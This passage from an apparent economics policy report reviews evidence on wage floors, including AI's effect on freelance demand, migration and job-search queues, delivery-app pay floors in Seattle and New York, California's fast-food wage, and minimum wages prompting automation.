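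### What generative AI has done to demand

Employers in Horton's experiment could not use a chatbot instead when freelancers became more expensive. Much of the work on these platforms is now exposed to AI, and demand for some of it has fallen. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues, who found that postings for automation-prone writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent, relative to more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

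AI and a wage floor do not harm the same freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research finding that top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than the rest and may have done worse. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites evidence that in work AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Combining AI with a floor could be especially hard on weaker workers, because AI puts both strong and weak writers out of work, they apply for the same remaining jobs, and the floor stops the weaker ones from competing on price.

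More recent data show demand moving between types of work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job postings on Upwork with what people use ChatGPT for. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, web development's share of postings fell by 2 percentage points, while mobile development's rose by 2.3. Data entry and transcription fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 per cent of postings, while video and animation gained share. Over a longer period, 43 of 63 categories fitted a simple substitution pattern, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share and other work gained it. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the results, and changes in share do not measure how many jobs disappeared.

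*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cautions that economic conditions may also explain some of the decline in exposed work. Spending data from individual firms come closer to showing substitution. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work on platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on it three years later. Among the firms that had relied on it most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 30 cents in the next most reliant group.

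Those figures probably understate the cost of replacing people with AI. Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped buying anyway. The estimates also leave out other AI suppliers and the cost of staff who run the systems.

These studies show that employers want less of some work at the same wage. They don't estimate how employers respond to a higher wage, so they don't show that demand has become more elastic. If AI really does a job for 3 cents on the dollar, the employer will use it whether or not a floor raises freelancers' pay by 10 per cent. A floor matters for jobs where AI, plus paying someone to check its output, costs about as much as a freelancer. There may be few such jobs in video production but many in translation and routine writing, where demand would then be more elastic than Horton's data imply.

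Freelancers also use AI. One who finishes twice as much in an hour may be worth hiring at a wage floor that would once have priced them out, which would counteract a rise in elasticity. Repeating Horton's experiment today, with randomly assigned floors on both translation and video jobs, would show which effect is larger.

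## Migration, job applications and search after wage floors rise

Unlike the freelancers in Horton's experiment, most job-seekers have at least a rough idea of where pay is higher. Economists have studied where these job-seekers move, how many apply for each job and how long they search.

### Migrants and the chance of a city job

Todaro (1980), in *Internal Migration in Developing Countries*, reviewed the first statistical tests of the Harris–Todaro model. The main test was whether the chance of getting a job helps predict migration after controlling for the pay gap. It did in studies of Tanzania, Kenya, Venezuela, Colombia and Yugoslavia.

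If people cared only about the expected wage, a 1 per cent rise in city pay and a 1 per cent rise in city employment would attract the same number of migrants. That was roughly the result in one Venezuelan study. In Tanzania, pay had twice the effect of employment. Migrants there may have expected to find a job eventually, and so cared more about what it would pay over the years than about their odds of getting it in the first year. A displaced worker who reasoned the same way would give more weight to the wage floor than to the shrinking number of vacancies.

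The Tanzanian study also provides evidence on the Todaro paradox, in which new city jobs raise unemployment. A 10 per cent better chance of a job was associated with 6.5 per cent more migration, and Todaro calculated that a 2.5 per cent increase would have been enough to produce the paradox. But he was reviewing tests of his own theory, and he called their support for it preliminary. Most of the studies he reviewed compared places at a single date, so cities with good job prospects may have attracted people for other reasons.

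*Rural-Urban Migration at High Urbanization Levels* (2020) applied a more demanding test, comparing actual employment rates in 449 Brazilian cities with the rates the model predicts. It found little support for the basic model, but versions that added informal work and housing costs did much better. The predicted relationships were stronger among people who had finished primary school but not high school, so the model may apply less well to accountants and programmers.

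### When migrants arrive for other reasons

Some migrants move to a city because of drought or falling crop prices at home. Like displaced workers, they need a new job for reasons other than higher pay elsewhere. If city pay is fixed, employers have no reason to hire the newcomers, so they end up unemployed or in informal work.

Kleemans and Magruder (2018), in *Labour Market Responses To Immigration*, used rainfall in migrants' home areas to study the effects of their arrival on Indonesian labour markets. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of migrants reduced employment by 0.24 percentage points. Most of the job losses were in the formal sector, while in the informal sector incomes fell. A wage floor in the formal sector would produce this pattern. *Minimum Wage Policy and Its Impact on Employment in the Urban Formal Sector* reports that Indonesia's minimum wages became binding for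 most formal workers, and that they reduced urban formal employment but improved the prospects of white-collar workers. A floor for AI-exposed office jobs would probably not have the same benefit for white-collar workers, because it would make them more expensive to employ.

*Rural Migrants and Urban Informality* (Imbert and Ulyssea, 2024) compares Brazilian cities that received more or fewer migrants between 2000 and 2010 because of price changes in the farming areas the migrants came from. Over that decade, a one-percentage-point rise in the immigration rate increased the share of workers in formal jobs by 0.4 percentage points and had no effect on unemployment. When the paper instead used droughts to measure year-to-year changes, formal employment fell and informal work grew, as earlier studies had found.

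Pay seems to explain much of the difference. Formal wages did not fall from year to year, but over the decade they fell by 2.2 per cent, which made it worthwhile for employers to create more jobs. In the published version, *Rural Migrants and Urban Informality* (2026), the long-run gains are weaker in regions where wages are more rigid. A floor set in dollars would constrain wages less as inflation eroded it, but a floor linked to median pay, like the one in Senator Murphy's bill, could block this adjustment for much longer.

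Emigration can also raise pay in the places people leave. Buller and Kleemans (2025) followed more than 36,000 Indonesians over 27 years and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the emigration rate increased the hourly income of those who stayed by 3.4 per cent. This supports the version of the Harris–Todaro model in which pay outside the wage-floor sector rises as people leave to queue for jobs in it.

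### Moving after an American minimum-wage rise

Most evidence suggests that American states and cities draw fewer workers after raising their minimum wages, the opposite of what we would expect if wage floors attracted people. *The Minimum Wage and Search Effort* (Adams, Meer and Sloan, 2018) cites three studies which suggest that workers are less likely to settle in places that raise the minimum, less likely to commute into them and more likely to commute out.

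Monras (2020), in *Minimum Wages and Spatial Equilibrium*, explains how this can happen with a model in which the direction people move depends on demand elasticity and on who pays for unemployment benefits. He estimates an elasticity of about 1 for low-skilled workers. In the simple Harris–Todaro lottery, a higher floor at that elasticity neither attracts people nor drives them away. In Mincer's version, people can start to leave at a lower elasticity.

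### More applicants for minimum-wage jobs

In *Job Queues and Wages* (1991), Holzer, Katz and Krueger looked for queues in a 1982 telephone survey of American employers. Each employer described the last person it had hired from outside and reported how many people had applied for the job. The full sample has 1,333 jobs, and the table covers the 946 that paid up to $5 an hour.

| | Paid below the minimum | Paid exactly the minimum | Paid more than the minimum |
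|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 63 | 192 | 691 |
| Average applicants per opening | 6.6 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Median applicants per opening | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average applicants, jobs within 25 cents of the minimum | 6.7 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

Better-paid jobs should normally attract more applicants, so a peak in applications at exactly the minimum wage suggests that the law had made those jobs unusually attractive and that employers had not cancelled out the higher pay by cutting benefits or making the work harder. After allowing for occupation, location, employer size and other differences, Holzer and colleagues found that minimum-wage jobs attracted 23 to 26 per cent more applicants than better-paid ones. They attracted 14 to 21 per cent more than jobs paying below the minimum, though that comparison rests on only 63 jobs.

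The peak in applications at the minimum wage is less sharp than the averages suggest. The medians differ by a single applicant, and jobs paying up to 25 cents above the minimum had almost as many applicants as jobs paying exactly the minimum. Some applicants may also have been unqualified.

Across all pay levels, applications responded less to pay than in the Harris–Todaro lottery. If each person could apply for only one job, applicants per opening would rise in proportion to the job's value. Using pay differences between industries, Holzer and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent higher pay brought only 1.4 to 4.9 per cent more applicants. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for employer size and union membership. But highly unionised firms attracted relatively many applicants, which matters if the floor comes from sectoral bargaining.

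Employers also received about 7 per cent more applications per job where the local unemployment rate was 10 per cent higher (for example, 6.6 instead of 6 per cent). A wave of AI layoffs would therefore increase applications per job even without a wage floor.

### Fewer job-seekers after the minimum rises

The number of applicants per opening can rise without more people looking for work. In *Minimum Wage Laws and Job Search* (2025, revised April 2026), Melo, Kaiser and colleagues measured the number of job-seekers directly, using data from one of the three largest American job sites for January 2021 to September 2023. They counted the people who clicked on at least one advertisement for a given low-paid job, such as cashier, cleaner or cook.

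The study focused on Hawaii and Nebraska, which passed new minimum-wage laws during this period, and compared them with 20 states where the minimum had not changed since 2009. Its measurement period began when workers could first be fairly sure of the rise, a few months before it took effect.

| | Hawaii | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the minimum wage | $10.10 to $12.00 (18.8%) | $9.00 to $10.50 (16.7%) |
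| Counted from | May 2022, when the legislature passed it | November 2022, when voters approved it |
| Change in job-seekers, retail and cleaning | −11% | −9.4% |
| Change in job-seekers, food jobs | −13.1% | −8.7% |

Only one state in each comparison raised its minimum, so a fall of this size could be a coincidence. To check, Melo and colleagues pretended that each of the 20 comparison states had raised its minimum on the same date. In retail and cleaning, only one of the 20 showed a larger fall than Hawaii, and only one showed a larger fall than Nebraska. In food jobs, three showed a larger fall than Nebraska. Combining the two states strengthens the evidence, at least for retail and cleaning. In eight other states that raised their minimums, most of the estimates were also negative, and none showed a statistically significant increase. The data are therefore better evidence that search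 did not increase than that it fell by any particular amount.

Clicks are also a limited measure of job search. A click takes a second, and the site's data do not show who went on to apply or who already had a job. The number of people clicking may fall simply because employers post fewer jobs.

That last gap matters because Melo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that workers who already have jobs search less. They cite a 2022 study by Faberman and others, which found that employed people do most of the searching for jobs. Before Hawaii's rise, a cashier earning $10.10 an hour who could get $13 elsewhere would gain $2.90 an hour by moving. Once her own pay is $12, she would gain only $1 and may stop looking. Melo and colleagues also allow that unemployed people may search less because there are fewer vacancies, or that employers may have made the jobs less pleasant to save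 money.

The share of searchers with jobs is lower in the American Time Use Survey, in which people keep a diary of one day. Adams and colleagues counted only about 27 per cent of searchers in the survey as employed, but the diary records only a person's main activity, so it misses anyone who looks at job advertisements while at work. Their averages also imply that unemployed people accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the search time in the diaries, so the unemployed may do most of the searching even if most people who click on an advertisement have a job.

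### How hard the unemployed search

Adams and colleagues used the diaries and two larger government surveys to study 259 state minimum-wage changes between 2003 and 2016. People without jobs were no more likely to start looking after a rise. Those already unemployed searched 16 minutes a day longer than their average of 21, but only in the month of the rise.

These changes were mostly small, averaging 53 cents. Adams and colleagues also looked only at the five months before and after each change, so they could have missed a queue that built up over a year or two.

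Piqueras (2023), in *Search Effort and the Minimum Wage*, found a more lasting response. He studied 49 larger rises between 1999 and 2019, focusing on the tenth of unemployed people most likely to earn close to the minimum if they found work. Their search effort rose by 6.1 per cent after minimum-wage increases averaging 12 per cent, and it stayed higher. Other unemployed people in the same states did not change their behaviour, which makes a local recession a less likely explanation.

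The extra effort did not help them find jobs faster. Piqueras calculates that it would have raised employment by 4 percentage points if each hour of searching had remained as productive as before, but there were fewer vacancies for each unit of effort, and the two effects cancelled out.

However, his measure of effort is indirect. The large survey he used does not record how long people search, so he predicted search time from their age, education, other characteristics and job-search methods. When he instead measured effort by counting the methods, it rose and then fell back, and the result was not statistically significant. His disagreement with Adams and colleagues about how long the effect lasts therefore depends partly on how accurate his predictions of search time are.

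British evidence comes closest to Harris and Todaro's prediction. *Do minimum wages increase search effort?* examined the UK minimum wage, including the higher National Living Wage introduced in 2016. After increases, more people joined the labour force and looked for work, but the employment rate did not change, which implies that unemployment rose. However, these new searchers had been outside the labour force, so most were competing with displaced workers for jobs rather than being displaced themselves.

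### How both findings can hold

Minimum-wage jobs can attract more applicants per opening even while the total number of job-seekers falls. The invented figures below illustrate this for a group of low-paid jobs before and after the minimum wage rises.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers who have a job | 600 | 450 |
| Searchers without a job | 400 | 440 |
| All searchers | 1,000 | 890 |
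| Openings | 100 | 80 |
| Searchers per opening | 10 | 11.1 |

The total number of people searching for work falls by 11 per cent, as it did for retail and cleaning in Hawaii, because many people with jobs stop looking. The number of searchers without jobs still rises by 40. Openings fall by more than the total number of searchers, so more people compete for each one. Openings would fall like this if fewer people quit. Melo and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Dube, Lester and Reich, which found that a higher minimum wage reduced both the number of people leaving jobs and the number starting them.

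Holzer and colleagues compared jobs at one time, whereas Melo and colleagues compared the total number of searchers in each state before and after a minimum wage rise. Applicants can move from one kind of job to another without changing that total. A floor for a few occupations would raise their pay relative to other jobs, so such moves matter more for it than for a statewide minimum.

### Workers who have no job to stay in

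Much of the fall in Hawaii probably came from workers who stopped looking for other jobs because their current pay rose. Displaced workers have no job whose pay could rise enough to make them stop looking. An occupational floor would even give those who took outside work more reason to keep applying to their old occupation. In the occupation where AI would lower pay to $32 an hour but the floor keeps it at $38, a former analyst who now earns $20 elsewhere would gain $18 an hour by returning, compared with $12 without the floor.

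Existing staff might still stop looking for other jobs, but this would reduce vacancies more than it would reduce hiring of displaced workers. Suppose employers in a covered occupation fill 100 vacancies a month, 80 of them with people from other covered employers. Those 80 moves create 80 of the vacancies, and the other 20 arise because people retire or leave the occupation. If only half as many people switch employers, vacancies fall to 60 a month, with 40 going to people who already have covered jobs and 20 still going to outsiders. Displaced workers lose out only if fewer people leave the occupation, which is likely if the floor widens the gap between covered and outside pay.

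Displaced workers could also face stronger competition. Holzer and colleagues cite Krueger's finding that the average applicant for a US federal job was better qualified when federal pay was high relative to private pay. Many federal jobs are office jobs, so they may resemble AI-exposed jobs more closely than restaurant jobs do.

The unemployed people in Piqueras's study are the group most similar to displaced workers, and they searched harder but found work no sooner or later. This is mild evidence against a large rise in unemployment. But they were younger and less educated than other unemployed people, and few are likely to have had the savings or specialised skills that make waiting attractive to a laid-off analyst. A state minimum wage also covers most of the jobs they could have taken, so they had little to gain by waiting for a better-paid one.

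None of these American studies observed whether people turned down outside work to wait for a better-paid job. A delivery company can record how long its couriers wait between orders, but the data usually don't show when a worker turns down a job offer.

Workers can also queue for jobs without searching much. Adams and colleagues cite research on an online job site, where people sent far fewer applications after their first week of looking. A former claims adjuster who expects her old employer to start hiring again might check its website once a month and ignore every other advertisement. She would add almost no clicks to a job site, but if she sent one application every four weeks, she would still count as unemployed in official statistics.

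## Pay floors for one industry: delivery apps and fast food

New York City began enforcing a pay floor for delivery apps in December 2023, and Seattle followed six weeks later. In April 2024, California introduced a $20 minimum wage for fast-food chains. All three floors apply only to selected work, as a floor for AI-exposed occupations would. For the delivery apps, couriers' waiting times can show queuing for work that clicks on a job site would miss.

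### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

When Seattle's law took effect on 13 January 2024, apps had to pay couriers at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for each order, or $5 if that was more. Paid time runs from when a courier accepts an order until the order is complete, so the app owes nothing for the wait before the next one. Tips do not count towards the minimum.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) uses records for August 2023 to July 2024 from Gridwise, an app that couriers install to track their earnings across platforms. It compares couriers who had earned over 80 per cent of their delivery income in Seattle before the law with couriers who had earned less than 20 per cent of it there. These shares exclude deliveries in the surrounding suburbs. The main results are for the busier half of couriers, 377 in Seattle and 908 elsewhere in Washington State,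 who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month.

| Busier Seattle couriers | Before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, with bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −26% among those still working |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | About zero after the first month |

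Pay per delivery rose by 34 per cent and deliveries fell by 26 per cent, so earnings were almost unchanged (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99). Earnings had risen in the first month, before orders per courier fell.

An and colleagues found no clear change in couriers' hours online, though that estimate is imprecise. The share of that time spent on deliveries fell by 11 percentage points. The wait between deliveries, previously six or seven minutes, grew by about five minutes. Couriers also drove about a quarter of a mile further between a drop-off and the next pick-up, so they were paying for petrol while they waited. The figures on waiting and distance come only from Uber Eats and Grubhub.

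The apps themselves caused some of the loss in tips. After the law took effect, Uber Eats and Instacart stopped offering Seattle customers the option to tip at checkout, and several apps added a fee of about $5 to each order. An and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have done this partly to turn couriers against the law. In that case, couriers might do better once the companies accept the law as permanent.

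### A queue made of waiting time

Seattle's delivery market resembles a small Harris–Todaro city, with the share of online time that couriers spend on paid deliveries in place of the chance of a job. If pay per delivery rises and anyone can log in, more people do so until longer waits cancel the gain. Unemployment here is the unpaid time between orders, which all couriers share.

Suppose couriers earn $24 for each hour of delivering and spend 60 per cent of their time online doing it. They earn $14.40 per hour online, the same as they could earn in other work. The law then raises pay to $32 per hour of delivering. The table shows two hypothetical ways earnings per hour online could return to $14.40.

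| | Before | Orders hold up, more couriers log in | Orders fall by a quarter, nobody new logs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent delivering | 600 | 600 | 450 |
| Hours online | 1,000 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| Unpaid hours | 400 | 733 | 550 |
| Share of time spent delivering | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Pay per hour online | $14.40 | $14.40 | $14.40 |

Each courier has the same experience in both cases, so we cannot tell from flat earnings which one happened. An and colleagues favour the entry of new couriers as an important part of the explanation. Within three months of the law, newcomers were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the study's data, while in the rest of the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers.

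That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because newcomers' deliveries, relative to the number of deliveries before the law, grew at almost the same pace in Seattle as elsewhere. Their share rose because established couriers made fewer deliveries. The law therefore didn't visibly attract extra newcomers. They kept arriving at the usual rate while the market shrank, which was enough to make everyone wait longer.

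Research on ride-hailing gives the entry explanation more support. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), whose work An and colleagues summarise, studied Uber's own increases in pay per trip. More drivers entered, and drivers spent more time idle, until hourly earnings returned to their original level. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) examined a pay standard for ride-hailing drivers in New York City and estimated that a 1 per cent higher fare reduced trips by 0.68 per cent. If demand for deliveries responds as weakly, the fall in orders alone would not cancel the rise in pay, and entry would have to account for the rest.

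Almost none of this would appear in official unemployment figures. US statisticians count anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, including a courier who spends 11 of 20 hours waiting. In an office occupation, where an employer hires one applicant and turns away the next, the same shortage of work would leave some people with full-time jobs and others with none.

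### The city's reply

Seattle's government disagrees that the law failed. *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, uses records that the five largest platforms must submit, covering 92,801 workers from January 2024 to June 2025. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, completed offers of work rose by 3.2 per cent, to about 203,000 a week. Average pay per hour online, after expenses and before tips, rose from $15.29 to $16.29, an increase of 4.2 per cent after inflation.

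Both comparisons start after the law took effect because the platforms had no duty to report earlier data. The office makes no claims about cause, and it notes that completed offers fell in the first weeks under the law. Both findings can be right, because An and colleagues measured that drop and the city measured growth from the lower level.

In its one comparison with the period before the law, the city compares average pay of $15.98 per hour online with an outside estimate that couriers had been making as little as $3.17. But the $15.98 leaves out tips, which by one estimate fell from nearly half of couriers' earnings before the law to about 14 per cent afterwards. An and colleagues also found that monthly earnings from base pay rose, and that the gain disappeared only when they counted the lost tips.

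According to GeekWire, the office objects that the Gridwise data cover only about 4 per cent of the workforce and over-represent heavy users. This skew matters less for the main result than for the total number of orders, because An and colleagues compared heavy users in Seattle with heavy users elsewhere. If occasional couriers took over some of the busy couriers' work, orders would fall further in the Gridwise data than in the city as a whole. Monthly earnings rose by roughly 30 per cent among the less busy half of couriers, but from only about $60, and the increase was not statistically significant. Many occasional couriers could therefore have gained a little while the busy ones gained nothing.

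The city's records also show that the number of courier accounts active each week grew by 12.9 per cent, four times as fast as the number of completed offers. However, paid hours per account did not fall, and on the four apps where couriers wait for orders, the share of online time they spent on deliveries fell only from 56.8 to 56.0 per cent. After any initial change when the law took effect, waiting times seem to have changed little over the following year. This is consistent with either a queue in equilibrium or a law that never affected waiting.

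DoorDash told GeekWire that its Seattle couriers earned over 20 per cent less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023. The company opposes the law, so its figure needs checking, but it has the 2023 records that the city lacks. Such records could settle most of the dispute if every large platform released them for Seattle and for a similar city without a floor. They would need to cover each courier's work across apps and include tips, expenses and waiting time.

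### New York made waiting expensive for the apps

New York's floor was $17.96 an hour when enforcement began, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Rights for NYC Restaurant Delivery Workers* now gives it as $22.13. Unlike Seattle's, it also covers waiting time. The department's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) describes two ways to comply. An app can pay the minimum rate for its couriers' combined time online, or it can pay only for trips, at a rate two-thirds higher. Since April 2024, an app can normally choose the second method only if its couriers spend at least 53 per cent of their online time on trips.

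Idle couriers therefore either cost the app money or put at risk its right to use the cheaper method. In Seattle they cost the app nothing. The department's figures, drawn from the apps' monthly returns, show a large change.

| Weekly average, New York City | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers who made a trip | 75,865 | 71,404 | −6% |
| Couriers who logged in but made no trip | 31,066 | 2,446 | −92% |
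| Hours on trips | 814,692 | 1,026,401 | +26% |
| Hours waiting | 1,050,727 | 260,349 | −75% |
| Deliveries | 2.63 million | 3.27 million | +24% |
| Earnings per hour online, with tips | $10.48 | $24.03 | +129% |

The share of couriers' online time spent on trips rose from 44 to 80 per cent. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) had forecast that apps would respond to a floor by using couriers' time better, raising deliveries from 1.6 to 2.5 an hour. By spring 2025, couriers were making 2.54 deliveries an hour.

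The timing suggests that both the higher pay and the limit on unpaid waiting helped reduce waiting. In the department's *Restaurant Delivery App Data*, waiting fell from about 1,021,000 hours a week in late 2023 to 560,000 in early 2024, when the higher pay was already in force. It then fell to 291,000 in the quarter when the 53 per cent rule began.

These figures exaggerate the change somewhat. A courier who waits an hour with two apps open counts as two couriers and two hours of waiting, and the department expected the floor to make couriers use fewer apps at once. The data also have no comparison city, so they cannot show how many orders New Yorkers would have placed without the floor.

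The growth in orders was also a weak test of how customers respond to higher prices, because they were paying about 60 cents less per delivery in fees and tips together. Consumer fees rose by $2.06 per delivery, but the average tip fell from about $3.84 to $1.18 after the apps made tipping harder. A better test came in January 2026, when the city made apps offer a tip before or during checkout. The department's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026) reports that tips nearly doubled, to $2.29, while orders stayed at a record 3.3 million a week. It also reports average earnings of $27.32 an hour.

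### Who got to log in

New York's apps reduced waiting partly by limiting who could work. Documented's *500 Complaints and Counting* (2024) describes a new system that required couriers to reserve times to go online. Those who had completed the most trips in the previous 28 days and kept a high acceptance rate chose first. DoorDash capped the number of couriers working at any one time. According to Fortune (2024), the companies defended shorter hours as a way to reduce downtime, in line with the law's incentives.

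A higher hourly rate did little for couriers shut out of work by these limits. Streetsblog NYC's *Maximum Rage* (2024) quotes Dendi Sherpa, a 22-year-old courier from Queens who had campaigned for the minimum. His pay had fallen because Uber Eats would not let him accept deliveries.

Access was tighter at first than the 6 per cent drop in couriers making trips suggests. Between the summers of 2023 and 2024, the number of couriers fell from about 74,000 a week to 54,000, although deliveries rose by 1 per cent. The number recovered later as orders grew. Some of the initial drop probably came from couriers who kept working but used fewer apps, though it is impossible to tell from the city's data how many did.

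Chamber of Progress' *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026), a paper from a technology industry lobby group, reports that Uber Eats at one point had over 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. The group argues against extending such laws, and the figure comes from a company that fought New York's pay floor in court. The figure also isn't a count of unemployed people, since joining the list is free and people on it may have jobs or deliver for another app. Before the floor, about 31,000 couriers a week logged in but made no trips, so many of those the apps shut out may have been earning very little.

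Seattle's apps could not respond in the same way. Under rules from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2024), an app must let couriers log in at any time and for as long as they like, apart from limits on consecutive hours for safety and certain deactivations. Seattle's couriers therefore share the available orders, much as in the Harris–Todaro lottery. New York's system of giving priority to recently active couriers is closer to seniority. In theory, seniority shortens a queue by persuading the people at the back to leave, but New York's apps did not leave that choice to the couriers.

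The rationing rule thus affected both how long people waited and whether the apps recorded the waiting. In Seattle, it appears in the apps' records as idle time. In New York, much of it disappeared from those records, and no one knows what the excluded couriers did next. The city's figures would look equally good whether these couriers found other work, which would mean the queue really did shrink, or kept looking, in which case they may have moved from unpaid waiting on an app to ordinary unemployment.

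An occupational floor for office work would divide workers more as New York's did, since employers give some people full-time jobs and others nothing. But an insurance company does not pay applicants to wait, so it has no reason to limit their number. Existing staff and applicants may also fare very differently. A 2022 study by Jardim and others, cited by An and colleagues, found that under Seattle's earlier citywide minimum wage, people already in work were no more likely to become unemployed, but fewer new workers found jobs. Displaced workers, like those new workers, would be applying from outside.

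Delivery is also a job a displaced worker might take while looking for something better. Under Seattle's rules, a laid-off support agent can start at once, though for little more per hour online than couriers earned before the rules. Under a New York system that rewards trips made in the past 28 days, the same person starts with the lowest priority for work. A pay floor on fallback jobs like delivery could therefore raise displaced workers' unemployment even if their old occupation had no floor.

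### California's $20 fast-food wage

Fast-food cooks and cashiers are ordinary employees with shifts and payslips, so California's law is closer to a floor for clerks or analysts. It covers chains with at least 60 locations nationwide and set their minimum at $20 an hour when the state minimum was $16. It also created a council that includes industry and worker representatives and can raise the rate. The council is one of the few American standards boards with real influence over pay.

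Economists disagree about whether California's fast-food minimum wage reduced employment. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025), in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, found that fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7 per cent relative to other states between September 2023 and September 2024, or by 3.2 per cent after allowing for earlier trends. Their median estimate is a loss of 18,000 jobs. Reich and Sosinskiy (2024), in *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California*, found that the law raised average pay by 18 per cent and did not reduce employment. In a 2025 update, Reich put the rise in pay at 8 to 9 per cent and again found no job losses.

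Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Clemens and colleagues start counting in September 2023, when the governor signed the law, so they include any jobs that restaurants cut in the six months before pay went up. A study that starts in April 2024 would include those cuts in its baseline. But the earlier start also captures any job losses at Californian restaurants that winter that had other causes.

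The dispute over job losses makes little difference to the predicted length of the queue. Even the larger estimate of job losses, combined with the smaller estimate of the pay rise, implies a demand elasticity of only about 0.4. The floor was 1.25 times the state minimum, the same ratio as in the earlier worked examples. If people outside the chains earned $16, the simple lottery model would predict 25 unemployed for every 100 original jobs if no jobs were lost, and 24 if 3 per cent were lost.

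Neither prediction is realistic, because a cook can work in a small café for $16 and apply to the chains after a shift. High turnover also means that vacancies come up often. But the studies can't show how much either factor shortened the queue, because none of them measures unemployment. Clemens and colleagues count jobs, as do Reich and Sosinskiy. Schneider, Harknett and Bruey (2024) found higher pay without shorter hours, but they surveyed fast-food workers, which leaves out people still waiting for a job.

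If 18,000 jobs did disappear, the people who would have held them may be working in other restaurants, studying or looking for work. State payroll records could show how many of the chains' 2023 staff had any job a year later. To find out whether the others were looking for work, researchers would need a survey that followed them after they left.

### Workers with more to lose by leaving

Few of the people in these studies had lost a job to technology, and that affects who waits for the jobs a floor covers. In Seattle, the competition came from newcomers who could try delivery work for an afternoon and stop if it paid badly. Occupations such as claims adjusting require training, so a floor there should attract fewer outsiders, and most of the people waiting will be those who used to do the work. They have more to lose by leaving than a courier who gives up on an app, so they would probably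 wait longer.

New Yorkers also ordered more food after the floor than before it, so the apps could eventually take back many of the couriers they had shut out. An employer that is replacing its support staff with software will not have that growth in demand. All three of these floors also raised pay above what employers had been offering. A floor that only stopped AI from pushing pay down would bring no sudden raise to attract newcomers.

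## Whether wage floors make employers automate

Harris and Todaro held each sector's capital fixed, so their manufacturers could respond to a higher minimum wage only by hiring fewer people. An insurance company facing a wage floor for claims adjusters can also buy software that does some of their work.

### How pay enters the decision

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the employer's choice task by task. A person doing the task costs an hour's wage. AI costs the computing it needs, including failed attempts, plus some of a person's time to check and correct the result. With *w* for the wage, *v* for the share of an hour that checking takes and *C* for the cost of computing, the employer uses AI if:

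*C* ≤ (1 − *v*) × *w*

In the occupation where AI would lower pay to $32 an hour and the floor keeps it at $38, suppose a worker needs a quarter of an hour to check AI's output on a task that would take an hour to do by hand. The employer saves money by using AI if the computing costs less than $24 without the floor, or less than $28.50 with it. The floor changes who does the work only for tasks whose computing costs fall between those two amounts, so its effect depends on how many such tasks there are.

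A floor can also discourage automation if it covers workers who are needed to use AI but not those whom AI replaces. For example, if it raised the pay of the adjusters who check the AI's decisions but not of the clerks whom the AI replaces, using AI would become more expensive but keeping the clerks would not.

### Robots in American factories

The best evidence that minimum wages affect automation comes from research on industrial robots. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) links records of robot imports to US Census data on manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. Its preferred method compares similar firms across a state border that share a local economy but have different minimum wages. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent relative to the mean.

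Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data cover about 240,000 single-site firms. The border comparison gives 8.4 per cent, and the result holds after controlling for firm size, age and industry.

The 8 per cent increase is relative to an adoption rate that may be low. If 50 firms in every 10,000 would have adopted robots anyway, a 10 per cent higher minimum wage would raise the number to 54. Import records also omit robots bought from American dealers, and a sample of single-site firms leaves out manufacturers with several plants, such as the big carmakers.

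Studies from other countries have similar findings. Lichtenberg reports that medium and large Turkish firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5 per cent in 2016, although there was no clear effect across firms of all sizes. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

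Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure changes in employment, and a firm that automates may grow and hire more people. Robert Seamans, one of the researchers, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not imply that minimum wages are "inherently harmful". On average, though, robots seem to reduce employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

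Their estimate relies on advances in robotics, which lower firms' costs. A robot that is worth buying only because the law raised wages saves the firm very little compared with the old wage. The firm has less room to cut prices and expand, so such a robot could lead to more job losses than the average robot.

### Workers in automatable jobs

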